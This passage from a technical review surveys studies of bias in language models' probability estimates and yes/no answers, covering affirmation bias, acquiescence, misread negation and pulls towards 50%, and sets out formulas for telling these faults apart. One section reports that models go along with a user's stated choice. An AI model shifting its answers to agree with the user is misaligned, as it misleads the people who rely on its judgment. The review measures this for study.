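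Two other comparisons suggest that a lean towards favourable answers is separate from the excess. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to social surveys with people's. Post-training made Qwen2.5 lean further towards kind and socially approved answers at four of five sizes, including 7B, where the excess in OptimismBench fell from 14.6 to 9.0 points. Survey answers aren't probabilities, but if both measures tracked a general preference for the good answer, they should have moved together. A favourable lean can also appear without post-training. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot weak research proposals. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recognised 19.0% of the weak ones and the post-trained version 19.2%, while both recognised more than 92% of the strong ones.

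### Other languages and other kinds of question

If the excess came from a quirk of English wording, it should change in translation. Cho and Koshiyama ran the test in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian on seventeen models, most of them from the main test. Each model's excess had the same sign in all six languages, and the average across models ranged from 6.5 points in Korean to 8.1 in Russian. The standard deviation was 7.2 points between models in the same language and 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Individual models can still vary more between languages. Mistral Small's excess was 9.6 points in English and 20.1 in Chinese, so a test in one language doesn't give the size of the bias in another.

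The sign did change when the researchers asked for recommendations instead of probabilities. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, they asked how strongly the model would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, on a scale from 0 to 100. The same formula gave negative scores for six of the seven models, down to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B. When they compared the importance of opportunities with that of risks, all seven scores were positive, from +16.2 to +42.3.

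These ratings need not sum to 100, so they don't show incoherence. An adviser may think poorly of two options, or consider both an opportunity and a risk important. The alternatives also weren't exact opposites. In one scenario, a council could approve a bike-lane proposal as written or postpone it for further study, but it could also reject it. The recommendation scores do rule out one simple explanation for the main result, that these models write high numbers whatever the scale. Llama's two recommendation ratings summed to only about 30 on average, while its two probabilities summed to 113.

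### Changing who wants the outcome

A test of optimism has to vary how desirable an outcome is while keeping the event and the question the same. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, did this with scenarios about an urn, a hurricane, a football match and a match of quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. In the football scenario, the model always estimated the chance that the Sharks would beat the Dolphins. The prompt gave a probability from simulations, such as 50%, and in the role-play versions the model played a Sharks fan, a Dolphins fan or a neutral spectator.

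This design isolates valence tilt, whereas a complement pair isolates affirmation bias. If t is the true probability, a is affirmation bias and v is valence tilt, the answer is t + a + v when the character wants the outcome and t + a − v when the character dreads it. The difference is 2v, because the question asks about a Sharks win both times and affirmation bias cancels.

The first experiment tested four models from early 2025 and found a clear effect in two of them, but only in sports scenarios where the model played a named character. When the stated probability was 50%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the Sharks a 66.5% chance when playing a Sharks fan and 40.0% when playing a Dolphins fan, so v was about 13 points. DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33.0% in the quidditch scenario. No model showed the effect for draws from the urn, even with $10,000 at stake.

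The second experiment used only the urn and increased the number of models to ten. Three showed clear wishful thinking once they were prompted to consider human biases, let the character's emotions guide them, and feel really hopeful. Claude Opus 3.0, for example, estimated a 65.7% chance of drawing a ball that would win the money and a 35.5% chance of drawing one that would lose it.

Strong optimism therefore doesn't seem to be these models' default, but the study's design made it hard to detect. Every prompt supplied a probability that the model could repeat, and OptimismBench's excess also vanished on items that supplied one. Yongsatianchot and Marsella also asked most of their questions in role-play, where a biased answer may imitate a fan well rather than give the model's own estimate. Nobody has yet tried their method on scenarios like those in OptimismBench. The shop considering online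 sales would suit it well, since the model could estimate the chance of a profit once for the owner and once for a competitor, with no figure to copy.

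## Yes and no answers: what tests of acquiescence found

Most studies of whether language models lean towards "yes" use one-word answers, not probabilities. They cover many more models than the forecasting studies and show no such lean in general. The direction of any bias depends on the model, the wording and the task. Some models answer "no" too often but give probabilities that are too high for both outcomes.

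### How a word relates to a probability

A tester can also calculate the excess from yes-or-no answers. Let p and q be the shares of "yes" answers to the two questions in a complement pair. The excess is still p + q − 1, and over a set of pairs it equals 2y − 1, where y is the share of "yes" among all the answers. A model that answers "yes" 39% of the time has an excess of −0.22.

This figure can differ from the excess in stated probabilities, because a one-word answer also depends on the probability above which the model answers "yes". Suppose a model puts the chance that the supplier delivers at 0.55 and the chance that it doesn't at 0.52, an excess of 0.07. If the model answers "yes" only above 0.60, it will answer "no" to both questions, and its excess in words will be −1. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15, the numerical excess rises to 0.10, but the excess in words is zero because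 the model answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. One-word tests can therefore exaggerate small inconsistencies when the probabilities are near 0.5 and miss larger ones elsewhere.

### The yes bias of 2023

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three variants of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whether English sentences were grammatically correct. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models scored only a little above chance, often changed their answers when asked again, and, unlike the human participants, answered "yes" too often.

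The finding depended on the prompt. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) gave the models the same question that the human participants had seen, and the yes bias disappeared in every model except one GPT-3 variant. They also compared the probabilities that models assigned to matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, without asking a question. On most kinds of sentence, the models almost always assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one, so their yes/no answers had understated their ability to tell the two apart.

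Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested nine models for five biases that people show in surveys and found no consistent human-like pattern. Only 176 of their questions concerned acquiescence. They reworded neutral choices as questions beginning "wouldn't you say" or "don't you agree" to invite agreement. Braun objected that "yes" and "no" are ambiguous answers to such questions, and designed a larger test partly for that reason.

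### Five wordings of the same legal question

Braun took 7,595 questions from nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. He put each question to five models in five ways. For a contract clause, the versions were:

- a choice between two named options, "Valid" and "Void"
- "Is this clause valid?"
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
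- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, the models said "yes" less often than they chose the first of two named options, whereas acquiescence like people's would have made them say it more often. Replacing the two options with a plain yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Asking "Do you agree" increased it by 29% to 187%. With "Do you disagree", where "no" means agreement, four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the two-option version.

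Braun's published counts support a weaker conclusion than a bias towards the word "no", because the correct answer was already the second option, or "no", for 51% of the English texts.

| Model | Second option, when both were named | "No" to the plain question | "Yes" to "agree" plus "yes" to "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 1.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 1.20 |
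| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 0.98 |

Llama-3.1-8B chose the second option far too rarely, and the yes/no question brought it closer to the correct answers. Compared with the correct answers, three models said "no" too often to the plain question and two said it too rarely. The change made four models 12 to 22 percentage points more accurate on the English texts and the fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, 2 points less accurate.

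The comparison for "disagree" has a further problem, because a model that kept its opinion would say "no" to this question as often as it had chosen the first option, not the second. Llama-3.1-8B had chosen the first option 86% of the time but said "no" 41% of the time. The correct share of "no" answers was 49%, and all five models gave fewer, between 8% and 47%.

The last column of the table treats "agree" and "disagree" as a complement pair. Four models have a positive excess of 0.20 to 0.30, which may come from trouble with the word "disagree" rather than from affirmation bias. Those four answered the "disagree" question correctly only 48% to 63% of the time. GPT-4o, which got 72% right, has almost no excess.

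In German and Polish, Braun found that wording had large effects, but not in a consistent direction. Each of these languages had only one task, so the difference from English may come from the task rather than the language. In the German task, the plain question asked whether a clause was void, and only 5% of the clauses were. Braun also acknowledges that he tried only one prompt for each wording and that results on legal texts may not apply elsewhere.

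### Accuracy when "yes" is right and when "no" is right

Questions with known answers allow a more direct test. Hasan and colleagues wrote 14,320 short prompts to test 29 models on inferences with words such as "might", "probably" and "must". For example, if somebody will probably be at a party, it is true that they might be there but not that they will certainly be there. The researchers asked about each conclusion in both a positive form ("Is it true that…?") and a negative one ("Is it false that…?").

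Their main score, the competence floor, is the lower of two accuracies, one on the questions where "yes" is correct and the other on those where "no" is correct. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to nearly everything, so it was right on 94% of the questions where "yes" was correct and on 9.5% of those where "no" was correct. Its floor of 0.095 reflects this imbalance, which its overall accuracy of 54.8% hides.

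Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B had the highest, at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642. Where they could, the researchers switched reasoning off or set it to its minimum, so these results are for immediate answers.

A model can have a low floor without leaning towards one word. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.469 because it was close to guessing on both kinds of question. A model's lean is its accuracy where "yes" is correct minus its accuracy where "no" is correct. Since the test asks about each conclusion in both forms, this difference equals the average excess in words. It ranges from −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B to +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B, with 15 models leaning towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Of the nine models with a floor above 0.5, seven lean towards "no".

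Whether models leaned towards "yes" or "no" depended on the inference as well as the model. When asked whether something probable might happen, 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes". When asked whether two events that are each probable will probably both happen, which doesn't follow, 13 leaned towards "yes" and 16 towards "no".

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, found that the same models can lean in opposite directions on different sets of questions. They tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two sets, each with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The first set covers general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. In the second, each question comes with a sentence of context. For example, given that Chao is making Yan's job easier, is Chao helping Yan? Without examples in the prompt, all four families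 leaned towards "yes" on the first set, but three leaned towards "no" on the second. Adding an instruction and two worked examples also reversed the lean for some families.

Bhatt and Ivanova asked why people tend to say "yes". If the only cause were that "yes" is common in the language people hear, models trained on text should show the same tendency. The models' results were mixed, which led Bhatt and Ivanova to favour a social explanation for people, such as the wish to avoid confrontation. They also measured how much each model preferred "yes" or "no" without a question. Subtracting that preference often overcorrected the model's bias or left much of it in place, so a fixed preference for one word can't be the whole cause.

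In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, Wang and Shi (2025) gave ten open-weight models 24,000 questions about whether a conclusion followed from two statements, and compared the first-token probabilities of "yes" and "no". They varied the modality, meaning whether a statement was plain, possible or certain. The models leaned towards "yes" for plain statements, slightly less so for possible ones, and towards "no" for certain ones. The same forms of argument appeared in all three groups, so the correct answers can't explain the reversal. In 710 human responses, modality had no significant effect on accuracy.

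### What "yes" means after a negative question

Some apparent leans toward yes or no are only misreadings of the answer. Hasan and colleagues replaced "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?", which can invite agreement, and made a similar change from "invalid" to "not valid". Across both changes, average accuracy for the 29 models fell from 52.3% to 33.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

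These models were probably still reasoning. If "yes" counts as agreement that the statement is correct, Sonnet's accuracy is 82.5% and Opus's is 79.2%, about the same as with "incorrect". The ambiguity also affects the competence floor, because one of the five main question forms has the negative version "Does it not follow that…?" Gemma 4 31B answered only half of the questions in that form correctly, compared with 85% to 100% in the other four. The strongest models' floors would probably be higher without that form.

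Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, tested directly what "yes" means in models' answers. They gave eight current models short stories about moral conduct in six languages and told them to begin a sentence with "yes" or "no". A separate model classified what the whole sentence asserted. On average, the opening word and the sentence disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. In English, the models used "yes" for agreement and "no" for disagreement 99% of the time after "Don't you think…?", but only 22% of the time after "Do you not agree…?" or "Do you not oppose…?". A test that treats "yes" the same way after each of these wordings can therefore show a lean when only the meaning of "yes" has changed.

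### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

All eight of these models leaned towards "no" on plain questions in all six languages. Huang and colleagues asked about each story with opposing terms, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" Their measure of the lean, which is half the excess, averaged −0.11, so the excess was about −0.22. Most of the models ran without reasoning.

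Some of these "no" answers may be legitimate, since an act may be neither right nor wrong. Another version of the test removes that possibility by making the model choose between two complete statements marked with letters, such as one supporting what a character did and one opposing it. In that version, every model in every language favoured the statement containing the word from the question, by 0.08 on average. So the models that leaned towards "no" when answering in words leaned towards the question's proposition when choosing a statement.

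In an earlier study, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these tendencies in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each of 18 moral dilemmas, Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Half of the prompts listed "yes" before "no", and the other half reversed the order. The average of the excesses under the two orders gives the lean towards a word, and half their difference gives the effect of position.

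With "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning said "no" to nearly everything, an excess of −0.91. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21, which implies an excess of −0.49 with "no" listed first. These figures are less certain than most because some of the model's replies were unusable. A model may also honestly neither approve nor oppose, but that wouldn't explain why the order of the words changed its answers.

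Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to test whether models still preferred the affirmative answer. This measure comes closest to affirmation bias because the affirmative answer isn't tied to a particular word. Sonnet 4.5 had no clear preference, at +0.04. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its ordinary excess with "yes" and "no" was only −0.08, which could be chance, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative by 0.42. Luna would have ranked among the least biased models on a test that used only "yes" and "no".

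Reasoning reduced some of these effects but not all of them. It moved the ordinary excess towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. Luna's ordinary excess hardly changed, but its preference for the affirmative fell from 0.42 without reasoning to 0.32 at low effort and 0.22 at the highest setting tested. A model may not reason even when the setting requests it. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort produced no reasoning in 99.1% of its replies, so testers should record how much the model reasoned as well as the setting.

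As with Jev's excess, the leans were largest where a model was close to indifferent and nearly vanished where it clearly favoured one course.

### A change of wording across 106 models

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, shows how far the wording of a neutral question can move the result. He asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow, and put the question about each option separately. The average share of "yes" answers gives the excess:

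| Neutral question | Share of "yes" | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?", naming only Luna | 48% | −0.04 |
| The same question, after naming both options | 31% | −0.38 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | +0.42 |

These differences need not be errors, because one name need not be better than the other and both may be good enough. But a researcher who treated the two options as opposites could report a strong lean towards either "no" or "yes" from the same models and decisions.

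Parikh also tested agreement with the user, which is closer to what survey researchers mean by acquiescence. Compared with the first wording in the table, ending the prompt with "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered the share of "yes" answers by 7 percentage points on average. Older models tended to say "yes" more often to this version than to the neutral question, and newer models less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share rose by 4 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell by 28. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Newer models therefore still go along with the user in some cases.

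### The same models in words and in numbers

Nine of the models that Hasan and colleagues tested also appear in Cho and Koshiyama's OptimismBench, where they stated probabilities for success and failure.

| Model | Excess in words | Excess in stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.34 | +0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.32 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +0.19 |
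| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.03 | +0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.53 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.39 | 0.00 |

The two signs are opposite for five of the nine models. The correlation is −0.34, which could easily be chance with so few models, but it gives no reason to expect that a model that says "yes" too often will also overstate probabilities. One test concerns logical inference and the other everyday scenarios, so the table can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of answering in one word. Li and colleagues held the questions constant for Qwen3.8-27B, and the sign of its excess still changed with the readout.

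GPT-5.4-mini's excess varied by task even among one-word tests. It was −0.34 on Hasan and colleagues' inferences, while on Huang's dilemmas it was +0.01 without reasoning and +0.19 with some reasoning. A yes/no result from one task therefore can't be used to correct probabilities, or even yes/no answers on another task.

Numerical ratings were steadier than yes/no answers in Huang's study. When the models rated how acceptable each course of action was, changing the scale or the wording typically moved the result by 0.10 to 0.21, on a range from −1 to 1. The yes/no excess reached −0.91 on the same dilemmas. However, the models were rating acceptability, not probability, and ratings that vary little can still be too high.

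## Telling the cause from the pattern of the errors

A lean towards "yes" and a misreading of "not" can both produce a mean excess of 0.05, so the mean alone can't identify which fault a model has. The difference matters because a correction that works for one may do nothing for the other. Comparing the excess for likely and unlikely events can often identify the fault, because the excess varies with likelihood differently in each case.

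### What each fault predicts

Suppose that, without the fault, the model would give the event probability t and its opposite probability 1 − t.

A constant lean towards "yes", which adds a to both answers, gives an excess of 2a for every event, likely or unlikely.

A model that ignores "not" has an excess of 2t − 1, which is positive for likely events and negative for unlikely ones. If the model ignores it in only a fraction m of the questions, the average excess is m(2t − 1), a line with a gentler slope. In a set balanced between likely and unlikely events, the positive and negative excesses cancel, so the error can't be detected from the mean.

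A model may also have a habit of giving certain numbers. Suppose it moves every answer a fraction w of the way towards a favourite number c. Its answers become (1 − w)t + wc and (1 − w)(1 − t) + wc, which gives

E = w(2c − 1)

A pull towards 50% therefore leaves the excess at zero, however strong the pull is. A pull towards a number below 50% makes the excess negative by the same amount for every event.

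Finally, the model may look mainly for evidence that the named outcome will happen. *Support Theory* treats a judged probability as a share of the evidence:

p = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that the judge sees for it. The opposite question puts s(not A) on top and leaves the bottom unchanged, so the pair sums to one. But suppose the judge multiplies the support for whichever outcome the question leaves out by a discount, d:

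p = s(A) / (s(A) + d·s(not A))
q = s(not A) / (s(not A) + d·s(A))

With d = 0.8 and equal support, both answers are 1/1.8 = 0.556, and the excess is 0.11. If A has a 10% chance, the answers are 0.122 and 0.918, and the excess is 0.04.

| Fault | Excess at t = 0.1 | at t = 0.5 | at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lean towards "yes" (a = 0.05) | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Ignores every "not" | −0.80 | 0 | +0.80 |
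| Pull towards 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Habit of low numbers (w = 0.25, c = 0.30) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Discounts the unnamed outcome (d = 0.8) | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.04 |

Complement pairs alone can't separate one-sided evidence from a lean towards "yes" that is constant in log-odds. Under one-sided evidence, the discount adds −ln d, or 0.22, to the log-odds of both answers at every probability, and a constant lean does the same.

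Sorting events by the model's own answers can accidentally produce the same slope as ignoring "not" would. If there are no market prices or past frequencies to sort by, the tester can sort by the answers from one run and calculate the excess from another.

### When the excess is flat

The first-token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B come closest to a constant lean, in this case towards "no". Li and colleagues grouped the pairs by how far the model's answer about a label was from 0.5. The mean absolute excess was 0.296 for the least confident answers, 0.333 for the middle group and 0.272 for the most confident. A discount would have made the excess shrink as the answers became more confident. Ignoring "not" can't be the main cause either, since the shortfall was larger when the opposite question didn't contain "not".

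PaLM 2's low answers to Pratt and colleagues' reversed questions could also come from a habit of giving low numbers. Overlooking "not" in 29% of the pairs would produce these answers, but so would moving every answer 28% of the way towards 0.25. The original events happened about a quarter of the time, so this shift would hardly change the average answer about them, but it would lower the average for their opposites by 0.14. The two explanations lead to different predictions for likely events. For an event with t = 0.8, the average excess should be +0.17 if PaLM 2 overlooks "not" and −0.14 if it habitually gives low numbers.

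Some direct evidence suggests that models have a mild tendency to give low numbers, though it concerns words rather than events. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentage each of eleven expressions stands for. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to about 96, those for "probable" and "improbable" to about 91, and those for "certain" and "impossible" to almost exactly 100. A model that first judged an event "likely" and its opposite "unlikely", then translated both words into numbers, would have an excess of about −0.04. People's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 85, so the models are more consistent than people here.

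### The pull towards 50%

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found errors that a pull towards 50% would explain. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rain and cold on a randomly selected day in England. For each pair, they asked for the probability of each event, of both, of one without the other, and of at least one. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

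P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The more added terms a sum had relative to subtracted ones, the further it rose above zero. Sums with equal numbers of each stayed close to zero. Human judgments show the same pattern. The larger models deviated less than the smaller ones.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. In this account, a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens in them, and combines the count with a prior belief that favours neither outcome. The prior works like β extra cases on each side:

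mean answer = N/(N + 2β) · t + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the mean answer is 0.8t + 0.1, which is 20% of the way from t to 50%. An event with t = 0.9 gets 0.82 and its opposite gets 0.18, so the pair sums to one. In the sum above, the constant 0.1 is added twice and subtracted once, leaving 0.1.

Affirmation bias would produce the same result, however, because adding 0.1 to every answer also makes that sum 0.1. Asking for the probabilities of an event and its opposite would have separated the two explanations. The two answers would total 1.2 if the model added 0.1 to each, but 1 if it pulled them toward 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths didn't ask about the opposite of an event on its own. They did find that repeated answers varied most around 0.5, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts, but they acknowledge that a rival account, in which noise corrupts the imagined cases, also fits the models' answers.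 They also suggest that next-token training itself makes models behave like the sampler, but this is a conjecture.

Jev's errors on text labels are a better test, because each text had three possible labels. A pull of w towards 50% should raise the average answer about a single label, which ought to be 1/3, by w/6. It should lower the average answer about "one of the other two", which ought to be 2/3, by the same amount. Jev's averages were 0.047 too high and 0.043 too low, and the two errors were almost as well matched within each of the two datasets. Both errors fit a pull of a little over a quarter, which would explain why Jev showed almost no excess when the opposite question left out "not".

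The pull can't be equally strong for every answer. If w were always 0.28, all answers would lie between 0.14 and 0.86, but Jev's ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. The Bayesian Sampler allows for this if N is larger where the evidence is clear. The pull also doesn't explain the excess in the version with "not". Most of that excess came from the 100 ChaosNLI items, where Jev rated negated statements 0.029 too high, while on PubMedQA it rated them 0.029 too low.

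Many language models instead avoid the middle of the scale. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites findings that models' stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100% and that reasoning models rarely give mid-range values. The excess stays at zero if a model pushes its two answers equally far towards opposite ends of the scale, but it becomes positive if the model favours only the upper end.

### Evidence for one side only

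The discount has a basis in research on human judgment. When people judge one possibility, they lump the alternatives together. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes how support theory implies that this reduces the alternatives' perceived support. But people don't always favour the named outcome, and Idson and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz in which pairs of judgments summed to less than one. To allow for sums above or below one, Idson and colleagues revised support theory's equation so that the named and unnamed outcomes can count unequally. In the version with a discount, a d of 1.25 gives an excess of −0.11 at even odds.

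The direction of the error may depend on how much evidence there is. In *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, Windschitl describes a 1998 experiment by McKenzie on two invented diseases, zimosis and puneria. Some participants learned separately which symptoms did or did not indicate each disease. They then judged patients who had exactly one of the two diseases. The probabilities they gave for the two diseases tended to sum to more than one if the symptoms fitted both, and to less than one if the symptoms fitted neither. Other participants learned which of the two diseases each symptom indicated, and their probabilities summed to close to one.

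In Windschitl's experiment, 440 students assessed two finalists for a political award. The students' percentages for the two summed to 105 on average when both looked strong and 99 when both looked weak. Other students chose phrases such as "quite likely", which Windschitl scored from 0 to 10. Their scores summed to 12.4 for strong finalists and 10.3 for weak ones, so asking for a number had hidden much of the effect.

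A tester could write two versions of each scenario, one with strong reasons for both outcomes and one with hardly any for either. A fixed discount would produce a positive excess in both versions. A judge who considers only whether the evidence fits the named outcome would produce a positive excess in the first and a negative excess in the second. Many OptimismBench scenarios, like the one about the student's final exam, give reasons on both sides, so this kind of judgment could contribute to the positive excess of most models.

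The results from Li and colleagues fit the discount only in part. Jev's mean excess was 0.13 for answers between 0.3 and 0.7, which corresponds to a d of about 0.77. For an answer of 0.05, the same discount predicts an excess of 0.02, close to the 0.01 they measured near the extremes. That match is weak evidence on its own, because almost any error shrinks near 0 and 1. A discount should also raise the answers to both questions by similar amounts, but Jev overrated single labels far more than their negations.

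Another prediction of support theory failed. Spelling out the parts of an outcome should raise its judged probability, so "neutral or contradiction" should get a higher probability than "not entailment". Instead, Jev gave the spelled-out version 0.050 less on average, and Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities gave it 0.063 less. As with people, Jev's probabilities for the three single labels summed to more than one, averaging 1.14 and exceeding one for 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's summed to 0.71 on average. Support theory isn't needed to explain Jev's total, because moving three probabilities that sum to one 28% of the way towards 50% also gives 1.14.

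### Overlooking "not"

Recent models still overlook negation in some tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* compared eight models' answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" After answering the original question correctly, the models repeated that answer for the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

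The models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Experiments on the models' internal workings suggest that a "not" weakens the retrieval of the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthens a favourite answer of the same type ("Paris"). When the original answer has strong support, the weakening may not be enough to stop the model from repeating it.

If probability questions work the same way, the share of overlooked negations, m, will grow as probabilities approach 0% or 100%, and the excess will rise more steeply than a straight line. If m were 0.1 for an event at 60% and 0.5 for one at 95%, the average excess would be 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second. But those earlier questions were open and had one correct answer, and a model may treat the "not" in such an odd question as a slip. All sixteen models in OptimismBench handled the negation correctly on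 the control items.

Two audits of moral judgment seem to show a more alarming failure. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas with a proposed decision, such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and asked whether they agreed. They report that four small open-weight models endorsed the act 24% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". They counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act, so the models agreed with "should not" 23% of the time. The table shows the results as rates of agreement (differences of 0.01 come from rounding).

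| Models and dilemmas | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Excess | Excess if they ignored every "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight, all 14 | 24% | 23% | −0.54 | −0.52 |
| Small open-weight, robbing the store | 52% | 0% | −0.48 | +0.04 |
| Small open-weight, firing on a building | 100% | 0% | 0 | +1.00 |
| US commercial, all 14 | 25% | 66% | −0.08 | −0.50 |
| Chinese commercial, all 14 | 37% | 79% | +0.16 | −0.26 |

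The first row almost exactly matches the prediction for models that ignore "not", but the next two rows contradict it. Models that ignored the word would have agreed with "He should not rob the store" about half the time, but these models never did. A general tendency to answer "disagree" explains this result better. In the other dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models agreed that he should fire and disagreed that he should not, which is coherent, although Elkins and Chun interpret these answers as a case of ignored negation.

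Some replies look like misread negations. Human coders found that 32% of the small models' replies gave reasons that contradicted the decision, compared with 13% for all models. A model that overlooked "not" would disagree with "He should not rob the store" and then give reasons against robbery. Of 102 replies scored as endorsing an act, 25 opposed it. The required format put the decision before the reasons, so the models couldn't correct it after writing them.

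*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a larger audit, told 23 models to think first. The excess was −0.51 for small open-weight models, −0.15 for US commercial models and +0.04 for Chinese ones. The small models would have had an excess of −0.42 if they had ignored every "not", so they must also have leaned towards "disagree" or rejected both proposals for some other reason. Rejecting both can be coherent if an act is permissible but not required. Only one of the 198 replies that coders examined in the smaller audit expressed that view.

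### Choosing a test that separates the causes

If a model overlooks "not", its excess in the three-question design should increase with the event's likelihood, but only in the version that contains "not". The other faults in the first table should produce similar excesses in both versions.

A tester can distinguish two of those other faults, a constant lean and a discount, by comparing the excess across events of different likelihoods, but this takes many events. With d = 0.8, the excess differs by only 0.07 between events with even odds and events with a one-in-ten chance. If the excess has a standard deviation of 0.17 across events, as it did for Qwen3.8-27B, the tester needs about 90 events in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

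A model can have several faults at once. To separate them, the tester can plot the excess against 2t − 1 and fit a straight line. The slope estimates the share of negations the model overlooks, and the line's height at even odds estimates the constant part of the excess. A hump in the middle of the plot suggests a discount or a lean that is constant in log-odds.

Questions with three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes can detect a pull towards 50% that complement pairs can't. A constant lean that adds a to every probability raises the sum for a pair by 2a and the sum for three outcomes by 3a. A pull that moves every probability a fraction w of the way to 50% leaves the sum for a pair unchanged and raises the sum for three outcomes by w/2. If the pairs sum to one and the triples sum to more than one, a pull is the more likely cause.

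The tester needs events of known probability to distinguish a habit of giving low numbers from a constant lean towards "no". Suppose a model with the constant lean subtracts 0.05 from every answer, and a model with the low-number habit moves every answer a quarter of the way towards 0.30. Both have an excess of −0.10 on every pair. But when the true probability is 0.10, the first model gives 0.05 and the second gives 0.15. When it is 0.90, the first gives 0.85 and the second gives 0.75.

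The prompt must not state the known probability, because models repeat it. Weather records are a good source of known probabilities, since they show how often it rains on a given date but the model has to estimate the figure. Resolved forecasting questions also work if the tester groups them by market price and compares the model's average answer in each group with the share that resolved yes.

Even when the true probabilities are known, a tester can't distinguish a discount on the unnamed outcome from a lean towards "yes" that is constant in log-odds, because the two produce identical answers. The tester has to change what the model considers. One way is to have the model write the case for both outcomes before it gives a number, and in another version write the same amount about the named outcome alone. If the model was neglecting the unnamed outcome, it should overestimate the named one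 by less when it writes about both, whereas a lean towards "yes" should be about the same in both versions.

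## What the bias does to AI forecasters

A bias of a few percentage points towards "yes" hardly changes a forecaster's average score. It can still cost users money, and whether a test reveals it depends on the test's questions.

### The cost in accuracy

Suppose an event has probability t and a forecaster with a lean of b gives it t + b. With probability t the event happens, and the squared error is (1 − t − b)². Otherwise the squared error is (t + b)². The expected Brier score is therefore

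t(1 − t − b)² + (1 − t)(t + b)² = t(1 − t) + b²

because the terms that contain b without a square cancel. A forecaster who said exactly t would score t(1 − t), so the lean adds b² for likely and unlikely events alike.

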